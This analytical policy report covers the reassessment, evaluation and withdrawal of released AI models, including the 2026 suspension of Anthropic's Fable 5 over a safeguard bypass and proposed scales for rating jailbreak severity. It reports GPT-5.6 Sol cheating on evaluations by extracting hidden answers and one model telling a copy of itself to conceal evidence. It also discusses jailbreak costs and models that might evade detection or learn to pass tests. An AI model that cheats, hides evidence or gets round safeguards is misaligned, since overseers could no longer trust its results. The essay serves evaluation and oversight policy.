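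Amodei rejects the letter's assumption that wide access will help defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Biology is a stronger argument against open release than hacking, because defenders can use a hacking model to find and fix the flaws attackers are looking for.

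Experience so far doesn't settle the dispute. Blanco reports that the researcher Nathan Lambert found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. That counts against predictions of immediate disaster. But a month is a short time, and when attackers use a downloaded model, the developer has no logs that could help investigators identify the model.

### Staged release

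Staged release is a compromise in which the developer hosts a model first and publishes the weights after learning more about how people use it. If a serious problem appears before then, the developer can still restrict the service and withhold the weights.

On 14 August, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it held back the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how vetted security partners took part in the evaluation before Z.ai published the weights.

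Two weeks is enough to run known tests but gives outsiders little time to invent better ones. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out. In the hacking example, the crucial scaffold appeared after four months.

A four-month stage would have caught it, but at a considerable commercial cost. An open model that now trails the closed frontier by four to seven months would trail it by eight to eleven, and a rival could publish first. A developer could reduce this cost by offering the hosted version to paying customers during the stage.

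Hosting also doesn't fully show what will happen after release. Safeguards restrict what users can do with the hosted model, and users may not be able to fine-tune it. The developer therefore has to test the model as attackers will have it, with the refusals removed and extra training on dangerous tasks. Otherwise, a lack of misuse during hosting may show only that the safeguards worked, and attackers can remove those once the weights are public.

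The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American developers a reason to complete the second stage. Companies that agree to publish capable models on a predictable schedule would get antitrust protection when they cooperate on security. Each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release. The institute admits that only a narrow range of models would be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

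### What a developer owes before publishing

Kapoor and colleagues ask developers to be open about which safety measures they have taken and which they leave to the companies that build on the model. Otherwise each may assume the other has dealt with a problem. The signatories of the July letter also favour rigorous evaluation, but they want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". A developer can wait for evidence of harm before acting on a hosted model, but it cannot recall published weights, so a rule that applies only after harm has occurred can protect people only from the next model.

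Seger and colleagues want a rigorous risk assessment that includes what others could do by fine-tuning the model, and they ask developers to consider less risky ways of sharing it. They don't expect every developer to do this voluntarily, so they suggest governments use liability, licences or fines when the stakes are high enough. Amodei wants mandatory pre-release tests of both open and closed models for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He thinks the tests should also determine whether a model's openness adds to the risk and whether newer training methods can reduce it. He accepts that such a system would have to include China.

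Both sides could agree on more, since most advocates already support testing and most critics would publish harmless models. A developer could test the fine-tuned model with the best public scaffolds, compare it with models already available, and add a margin for later gains in capability. If the results suggested a substantial new danger, the developer could give defenders early access and delay releasing the weights until they had fixed the most serious flaws. The two sides would then disagree mainly about uncertain results. Critics would keep the weights private until the developer had shown that release was safe enough, while many advocates would publish them unless someone had shown that release was too dangerous.

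## Does reassessment find capability gains in time?

When someone publishes a scaffold that takes a released model past a capability threshold, attackers can download it the same day. No reassessment will be fast enough to stop the quickest attackers, but a fast one gives attackers less time to use the scaffold before the developer responds. How quickly the developer reassesses the model depends mostly on whether it starts a test when it hears about the scaffold or waits for the next scheduled one.

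Suppose a developer retests its model every 26 weeks, about the interval in Microsoft's framework and the EU's Code of Practice. The scaffold is equally likely to come out at any point in the cycle, so the average wait for the next test is 13 weeks. If testing takes four weeks and adding new safeguards takes another two, attackers have an average of 19 weeks to use the scaffold before the safeguards are in place. If the developer instead notices the scaffold within a week and starts testing right away, attackers have at most seven weeks.

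| Arrangement | Weeks before testing starts | Weeks of testing | Weeks to add safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every 26 weeks, average | 13 | 4 | 2 | 19 |
| Test every 26 weeks, worst case | 26 | 4 | 2 | 32 |
| Test every 13 weeks, average | 6.5 | 4 | 2 | 12.5 |
| Trigger noticed within a week | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Trigger, quick test, safeguards ready in advance | 1 | 1 | Less than a day | About 2 |

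In the earlier illustration, a dangerous model caused expected damage of $500 million a month. At that rate, the expected damage over the 12 weeks between the schedule and the trigger is about $1.4 billion.

The 19-week average assumes that the next scheduled test uses the new scaffold or something as good. Let $I$ be the interval between tests and $p$ the chance that any one test does so. If each test is independent, the average delay in weeks is

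$$\frac{I}{2} + \frac{1-p}{p}\,I + 4 + 2.$$

With $I = 26$, this gives 19 weeks if $p = 1$ and 45 weeks if $p = 1/2$. Better elicitation can therefore save more time than a shorter interval.

Triggers also fail if nobody notices the event. A developer that spots half of all new methods within a week, and relies on those unreliable scheduled tests for the rest, takes 26 weeks on average to find a capability gain. If attackers build a scaffold and keep it secret, the developer has no publication to notice and must either invent something similar or recognise the attackers' activity in its logs.

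### What shortens each part of the delay

Halving the interval between tests saves 6.5 weeks on average but doubles the number of tests. Watching papers and software repositories for new methods takes much less work and saves more time, provided that someone is assigned to do it.

An evaluation by METR usually takes at least one to two weeks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the infrastructure breaks and some tasks need fixing. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated or ran out of tokens.

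A developer retesting its own model can skip some of this, since it already has access, working tasks and earlier results to compare with. It can also begin with a small test. AISI described a tiered system in which automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Worrying results lead to slower tests with more manual work. AISI warned that it was still unclear when a light test can replace a heavier one. If the light test misses a capability gain, the developer won't go on to the slower tests that might have caught it.

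The last two weeks depend on preparation. A developer that hosts its model can also restrict hacking requests while it tests, so that attackers face some limits after one week instead of seven.

### When the measurement changes and the model doesn't

METR has published several estimates for models that stayed the same, so its record shows how much a capability figure can move by itself. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that the model would complete half the time. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

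$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes on a task, $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the value of $t$ at which the chance is one half.

METR first estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At an 80% success rate, the estimate was only 27 minutes.

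On 29 January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, including 31 that take a human eight hours or more, up from 14. The time horizon of Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of the older GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. GPT-5's time horizon therefore went from about 16 times that of this GPT-4 version to about 59 times. A company that clears models by comparing them with an older one could reach a different answer on the new tasks.

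METR then found a mistake in its fitting method, a penalty that made every curve a little too shallow. Removing the penalty on 3 March lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). By October, METR's data file listed a time horizon of about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5, almost exactly its original estimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The model's time horizon at 80% success had risen from 27 minutes to about 49.

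The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was even more sensitive because the model was close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Its time horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes on only the tasks METR had kept private. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspected the difference was mainly due to the small number of tasks.

METR also altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. This lowered its time horizon from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve slope gently, so it stays above 50% up to longer task lengths. Without those failures, the curve could fall more steeply and reach 50% at a shorter task length.

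OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced the widest range, because it cheated so often. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) arrived at three estimates:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure;
- 71 hours if evaluators discard the attempts that involved cheating;
- over 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

The 95% interval for the middle figure ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the general trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals in software and research.

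How to score cheating depends on the threat being assessed. Copying a hidden answer doesn't show that the model could have done the work. But a model that finds and exploits a flaw in its test environment has shown some skill at hacking, and an attacker would be willing to use such a shortcut.

### What a new figure should set off

Shifts like these complicate any duty to reassess on new evidence, such as the one in the EU's Code. Suppose a developer had argued that Opus 4.5 was safe because its time horizon was under five hours. The estimate rose from 4.8 hours to 5.3 in January, then fell to about 4.9 in March. If exceeding five hours were enough to require a full assessment, the developer would have begun one in January that the estimate no longer justified two months later.

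METR's first 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 110 minutes to 1,268 minutes (about 21 hours). METR thought the upper end was probably noise, but the measurement alone could not show that the true figure was below five hours. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the time-horizon paper's main authors warned that many people overstate how precise these measurements are.

A developer that relies on the cautious end of an interval won't need a new assessment each time the estimate shifts inside it. When a new test moves the estimate outside the interval, the developer should run an older model on the same test. If both models' scores rise, the new tasks may be easier, and a threshold set on the old tasks needs adjusting too. If only the statistics need correcting, the developer can recalculate the result from old data, without new runs, and check whether its conclusion holds.

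A change in measurement can still reveal a real danger. If a better test shows that a model was always above the threshold, attackers have had the capability since release day, whereas the danger from a new scaffold begins when someone invents it. METR published its first estimate for GPT-5 in August 2025 and the higher one in late January, nearly six months later. If that difference had crossed a threshold for a dangerous skill, even a response within a day of the new figure would have come nearly six months late.

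### Few published retests

The strongest evidence for reassessment would be a case in which a developer or an institute retested a released model with better elicitation and reversed its earlier judgment of the model's safety. Few published cases clearly fit this description. Developers may have unpublished ones, since they have little reason to disclose that they released a model based on a wrong estimate.

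AISI's work on token budgets comes closest. It runs models on a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could finish the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures. The Decoder reports that the models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and that some tasks needed 50 million.

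AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security firm Irregular, also found higher success rates with larger inference budgets. These results don't show a company reversing a release decision. AISI was studying evaluation methods and had no such decision to reverse.

METR made a smaller comparison when it changed its evaluation software in January. It ran five released models on its old tasks with both the old software and the new, which had somewhat different prompts and scaffolds. Two models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software. For o3, the time horizon was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new. On the new tasks, the differences almost disappeared. So changing the scaffold doesn't always reveal much more capability, at least when both scaffolds are general-purpose tools. The much larger gains that Riegler and colleagues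 cite came from comparing a wide range of harnesses.

Anthropic may therefore have been right in 2024 when it judged that leaving some elicitation techniques out of its tests had made little difference to the risk. But too few retests have been published to show how often such omissions hide a dangerous capability, so the short list of known cases is not evidence that this is rare.

A retest can also miss a capability gain if the model already scores near the test's maximum. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded at almost all of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. If a new scaffold made either model twice as capable, its score on the suite would barely rise. METR (2026) described its own new tasks as nearly saturated in its February progress report, within weeks of introducing them, and by May it was warning that estimates above 16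 hours were unreliable.

### Evaluators' time and access

METR does not promise to measure every model. Its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. When Metavert checked on 6 October, METR had logged no update on its page since 8 May. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in that time, but an evaluator that is behind on new models will struggle to revisit old ones.

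In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling every eight months. It later cut that doubling time to about half, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. This trend is across successive models and doesn't show how fast any one released model improves. But it means evaluators have to build harder tests more often, which takes time from the same staff who are needed for retesting.

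Outside evaluators also need better access to models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies often give them limited access, little information, and days rather than weeks for testing. AISI and the evaluation group Apollo, for instance, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Short tests are more likely to miss a capability because evaluators have no time to adapt their methods, fix errors and rerun tests.

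After release, anyone with an account can test a model for as long as they like, but only in its commercial version. Charnock and colleagues point out that this version's safeguards can hide the model's capabilities, and that limits on requests may prevent evaluators from collecting enough results. An ordinary customer may therefore be unable to confirm that a new scaffold has made a model dangerous, even if an attacker with a good jailbreak already knows.

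Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluators. The lowest lets them only send requests and read answers, with minimal information about the model. The middle level adds substantial information and a limited view of the model's internal workings. The highest allows full inspection and fine-tuning. They suggest that the lowest level might suit a minor update, and that the highest might suit an evaluation whose result will determine a deployment decision. By that reasoning, a retest that could lead to a model's withdrawal from the market calls for the highest level, even though the model has not changed since its release.

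Evaluators also need old models to remain available. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Retesting matters less once nobody can use a model, but if a developer cleared a newer model by comparing it with a retired one, outsiders can no longer check that comparison with a better test.

Evaluators may get good access only under terms that restrict what they can publish. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without safeguards and let it read the model's raw reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR understood that OpenAI was checking only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and it told readers not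 to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Under such terms, an evaluator might find a dangerous capability gain quickly but be unable to warn anyone outside the company.

### What monitoring can notice

A trigger only works if somebody is watching for it, and the people who monitor AI systems have few settled methods. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), compiled for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the problems they face, based on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. Practitioners described a lack of trusted standards, high costs and a shortage of qualified staff. One participant did not know what the plan was after monitoring found an anomaly. Another complained that outside evaluations are often "one-off events".

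Rao and colleagues list the timing of reassessment as an open question. Practitioners had not agreed on how often to re-evaluate a model, what should trigger it, or whether to stop once a more powerful model is in service. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, before the EU published its Code, which now specifies the frequency and triggers for signatories. The study records what participants said and doesn't measure how common each problem is, but it still shows that the Code set rules for a practice that barely existed.

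Much of the monitoring that Rao and colleagues describe is meant to detect systems that get worse, by checking whether a product still works as intended or whether its accuracy has drifted since release. This monitoring may miss a sudden improvement at hacking, because customers' ordinary tasks still work as before. To catch the improvement, the developer has to look for a different pattern, such as a group of accounts that suddenly completes long attacks that used to fail halfway.

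OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its models inside the company uncovered misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, including incidents in which a model told another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared the incidents, but worried that later models might misbehave less visibly because they had learned to avoid detection. It noted that an ordinary evaluation before release cannot rule this out.

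### Models that learn after release

Today's leading models don't learn from their conversations with users. A chatbot may store a user's name or look up a document, but its weights stay the same until the developer releases an update, so evaluators can retest a specific version.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if models updated their weights while in use. In its example, a coding assistant picks up attack techniques from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It also learns that users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, so it refuses less often. After six months, it is more capable and less guarded than the version evaluators approved, though no single update caused the change. Constant testing may not solve the problem, because the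 model could learn from the tests how to pass them.

Leading models were not yet learning this way on a large scale when the piece appeared in January 2026, and its author thought that was still some way off. One proposed remedy is a *drift bound*, a limit on how far a model may change from its evaluated state before it is automatically reassessed.

A drift bound could start the test before the model becomes dangerous, which a trigger for published scaffolds can't do. Suppose a model first scores 30 on a set of hacking tasks, its users' improvements add one point a week, and the threshold is 50. It reaches the threshold in week 20. On a 26-week schedule, testing starts in week 26 and new safeguards arrive in week 32, so attackers have 12 weeks to use the model after it reaches the threshold. If the developer instead runs a quick test every week and starts a full assessment after a ten-point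 rise, the assessment begins by week 11 and safeguards are ready by week 17, three weeks before the threshold. The quick test has to measure hacking, because a general measure of how much the weights have changed could stay within its limit while the model keeps getting better at hacking.

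## What finding justifies withdrawing a model?

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two of the world's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all its customers. It is the clearest case so far of a government forcing a leading model out of service over a test result. The result was a safeguard bypass, not evidence that the models were more capable than Anthropic thought. But officials had to judge how much danger a new and disputed finding revealed in a product people were already using, as they would have to with a capability finding.

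### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic knew that the underlying model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. It relied on the safeguards to keep the public from using that ability, and did not make an inability argument for Fable 5.

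Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past those safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Amazon took the finding to Anthropic first. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies had called by the next morning.

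Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no details.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's written order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the government had never before applied this type of export-control letter to AI models. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality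 in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

On 26 June, Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Mythos 5 came back first despite its weaker safeguards, presumably because officials knew exactly who would be using it.

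### The government's case

Lutnick's June letter warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to Reuters reporter Freifeld. Bloomberg reported, in an account carried by News Times, that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be true if Lutnick named a danger without explaining how Amazon's finding related to it.

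Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reports. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said this kind of letter didn't require their review. Outsiders still can't see what CAISI had concluded by 12 June, or whether it had tested the bypass by then.

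Officials had a reason to treat Fable 5 differently from its rivals. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A flaw in a model's safeguards matters more when the capability they restrict is more dangerous.

Officials were also unhappy with how Anthropic responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the company had dismissed the finding as isolated, and that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If that is accurate, it is a fair argument for acting sooner, because officials have less reason to wait for more tests when a developer insists that nothing is wrong than when it has already limited the risky requests.

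Another reason for caution is that Amazon's demonstration, like any elicitation, gave only a lower bound on what the bypass could do. The researchers had used it to find some fairly simple flaws, but an attacker might have used it on harder code and found flaws that no other public model could find. On Friday afternoon, nobody in government could safely rule that out.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's main reply was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It reports that several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws when it gave them the tasks in Amazon's report. Every model it tried could reproduce the single exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

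Anthropic also explained why a bypass might be harmless. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user who gets past the classifiers may therefore reach only ordinary security work that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution, which is what Anthropic believed Amazon's researchers had done. A *universal jailbreak*, which unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would be far more serious, and Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5.

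The comparison with weaker models is strong evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report but less strong evidence about the technique, because those flaws were easy enough for the weaker models to find. A better test would start with flaws that Mythos 5 can find and other public models can't. Evaluators would then use Amazon's technique on Fable 5 and count how many of those flaws the model found. If it found none of 50, its true success rate on such flaws would very probably be below 6%. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its public account does not describe such a test.

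Second, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, that a narrow, potential jailbreak should not be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It wrote that every safeguard in the industry has narrow bypasses, so applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" at the leading companies.

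Anthropic's prediction follows if any bypass of any model is enough to justify withdrawal. The official's account suggests a narrower rule, under which a bypass justifies withdrawal only if the model is at least as capable as Mythos. That rule would not have applied to Anthropic's rivals in June, but it would have once they caught up. By August, the open model GLM-5.3 was building working exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line. A threshold fixed at one model's level soon applies to many models, including some that nobody can withdraw. Anthropic's prediction was therefore exaggerated for June 2026 but a reasonable warning about the following year.

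Both versions of the rule leave out whether the bypass lets users use the exceptional capability. If it doesn't, withdrawing the model reduces the danger very little, however capable the model is.

Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants them to do so through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The lack of published reasons is more troubling given the history between the two sides. Freifeld reports that earlier in 2026 the government put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This doesn't show that the June order was a reprisal, but outsiders can't rule that out without seeing the technical findings.

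### What others have checked

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. Moussouris's opinion deserves more weight than a signature on the letter because she had seen the evidence, but reading a report can't confirm its results the way rerunning the tests could.

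On 29 July, FAR.AI, a research non-profit, published an independent check of Fable 5's safeguards in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It combined known jailbreak methods automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as hacking. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each.

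FAR.AI published these results four weeks after Fable 5 returned, so they are limited evidence about the safeguards Amazon had tested. They also don't rule out narrow bypasses, and FAR.AI warns that they are not a certificate of safety.

| Claim | Who made it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's technique got past Fable 5's safeguards | Amazon | Anthropic confirmed it |
| Weaker models could produce the same results | Anthropic | Moussouris's reading supports it; no published rerun found |
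| Fable 5 has no known universal jailbreak | Anthropic | FAR.AI found none in its own tests |
| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | CAISI tested the safeguards, according to Anthropic; no published figure found |
| Foreign military intelligence might use or obtain the models | Commerce Department | No published assessment found |

### The fix and its price

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier against the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that the output in the remaining cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

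A block rate of 99% offers less protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 69 attempts would give an even chance of getting through at least once. In practice, repeated attempts at the same request may fail for the same reason, and monitoring may catch the user first. The figure also applies only to Amazon's technique, so it is weak evidence about variations invented later.

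The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure. Users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive at launch, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. If Anthropic was right that the bypass was harmless, the fix blocks more of these users' harmless requests while preventing almost no attacks.

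Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why Fable 5 had to stay offline until Anthropic had replaced the classifier. But only Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion is public. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick explaining the final decision by citing his department's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. His wording suggests he thought the risks had changed since 12 June.

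The episode also led to a better way to report bypasses. Anthropic opened a disclosure programme that anyone can use without signing a confidentiality agreement. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* adds that researchers can publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and can warn other companies whose models have the same problem. The programme pays nothing and covers only hacking. Anthropic also promised to monitor the main channels for these reports around the clock, which should make warnings less likely to go unanswered.

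### How much a withdrawal prevents

Let $D$ be the monthly damage that a finding would imply if it were correct, and $p$ the probability that it is correct. Some attackers will switch to another model if this one disappears, so let $q$ be the share of the damage that withdrawal would prevent. If the model is worth $B$ a month to its developer and users, withdrawal does more good than harm when

$$p\,q\,D > B.$$

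In the earlier illustration, a dangerous model caused expected damage of $500 million a month and was worth $250 million, so withdrawing it makes sense only if $pq$ is above one half. If officials are 90% sure of the finding and nearly all attackers would be stuck without this model, $p$ and $q$ are both 0.9, and withdrawal prevents $405 million of expected damage a month. If other models work almost as well and $q$ is 0.1, it prevents only $45 million. Anthropic was in effect arguing that $q$ was close to zero for Amazon's technique. If so, even certainty about the bypass would not justify withdrawal.

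Passing this test isn't enough to justify withdrawal if a narrower measure would do better. Suppose the developer could send all hacking requests to a weaker model, at a cost to users of $20 million a month, and this would stop 80% of the preventable damage. With $q$ at 0.9, the restriction would save $324 million, for a net gain of $304 million, compared with $155 million for full withdrawal. If it stopped only 30% of the damage, its net gain would fall to about $102 million and full withdrawal would be the better choice.

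Anthropic could have taken a narrower measure of this kind in June. It already had a system for sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and it could have set the classifier to block nearly all security work while it investigated. Defenders would have temporarily lost a useful tool, but most other customers would have noticed little. The government could have asked for this first, or Anthropic could have volunteered it.

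A short suspension is also easier to justify than a long one, because officials can use it to find out what $q$ is. At the illustrative value of $250 million a month, a two-day suspension costs about $17 million and an 18-day suspension costs $150 million. Rerunning a few of Amazon's prompts on weaker models should take no more than a couple of days. If the weaker models reproduced everything, the case for keeping Fable 5 offline would depend on evidence that the technique also worked on harder flaws, which the government has not publicly shown it had.

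### A severity score for bypasses

Anthropic responded to the dispute by drafting a common scale for bypasses, so that developers and governments could at least discuss the same quantity. In its July draft, Anthropic scores a bypass on four factors:

- *capability gain*, or how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools and models already available;
- *breadth*, or how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on;
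- *ease of weaponization*, or how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack;
- *discoverability*, or how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

Evaluators add up the scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass gets level 0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Evaluators can't lower it, but they can raise it, for example if the model has revealed a severe, previously unknown flaw in widely used software or if nobody can fix the bypass soon.

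The baseline for capability gain moves as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A bypass would have been serious if it let a model discover the flaw before any other tool could. The same behaviour today scores zero for capability gain because every scanner can detect Log4Shell.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers only bypasses of hacking safeguards. It uses nearly the same four factors but scores each from 0 to 3 and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls the two documents strikingly similar, and Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework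 before then.

The table applies the Forum's factors to Amazon's technique, as public accounts describe it, and to an invented severe case. In the severe case, a single prompt posted on a public forum lets a novice make Fable 5 write malware, and find and exploit flaws that no other public model can find.

| Factor | What 0 means | What 3 means | Amazon's technique | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
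| Capability gain | No better than existing tools and models | As capable as the model without safeguards | 0, if Anthropic's tests are right | 3 |
| Scope | One action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack | Low: it found flaws and wrote one exploit | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack | Unclear: simple requests, but little sign of a complete attack | 3 |
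| Ease of discovery | Needs a large budget or special access | Anyone can look it up | Fairly high: it resembled ordinary defensive work | 3 |

The severe case gets the top rating. Amazon's technique was probably easy to discover, but it gets the bottom rating because it scored zero for capability gain. Anthropic produced that score itself and has an obvious interest in it. Agreeing on who runs the comparison therefore matters much more than agreeing on a scale, and a government that wants to use the scale should have CAISI or another outside evaluator measure the gain.

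If a trusted researcher had reported the severe technique privately, it would score lower on discovery. That makes sense if the score is meant for deciding what to fix first, since the developer has some time before attackers find out. But if the technique is simple enough for someone else to discover independently, staff would need to use their discretion to keep the rating high.

Another problem is that the baseline, the tools attackers already have, changes over time. FAR.AI needed only $24 to find a universal jailbreak in Grok 4.5's hacking safeguards. If evaluators include jailbroken models in that baseline, the least careful company lowers the scores of bypasses found in every other company's models. This is sensible when deciding whether to withdraw a careful company's model, because attackers would use the other one instead. But each new model can then score zero compared with the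 last while attackers' abilities keep growing. A regulator using the score would also have to identify the model that set the baseline and decide whether to act against it.

Neither scale yet sets a threshold for withdrawing a model. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms that a bypass is in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. It doesn't name a level at which it would withdraw the model. The Forum's scores rank bypasses so that companies know which to fix first, as Kumari describes in *Explained*.

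### Grading capability findings

The four factors would need only small changes to cover a finding that a model is more capable than its developer thought. In the earlier example, an outside group's scaffold raised a model's score on 100 hacking tasks from 30 to 55. Evaluators would measure capability gain by running the same scaffold on other public models, and the gain would be zero if an older model did just as well. Breadth would depend on how many kinds of task improved, and ease of weaponization on how much skill it takes to run the scaffold. Discoverability would get the highest score because the group had published its work.

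A severity score of zero would mean that withdrawing this model would achieve little. The developer would still have to reassess the model, because the original case for releasing it would have failed. Developers can use the capability threshold to decide whether that case still holds, and the severity score to decide how urgently to respond.

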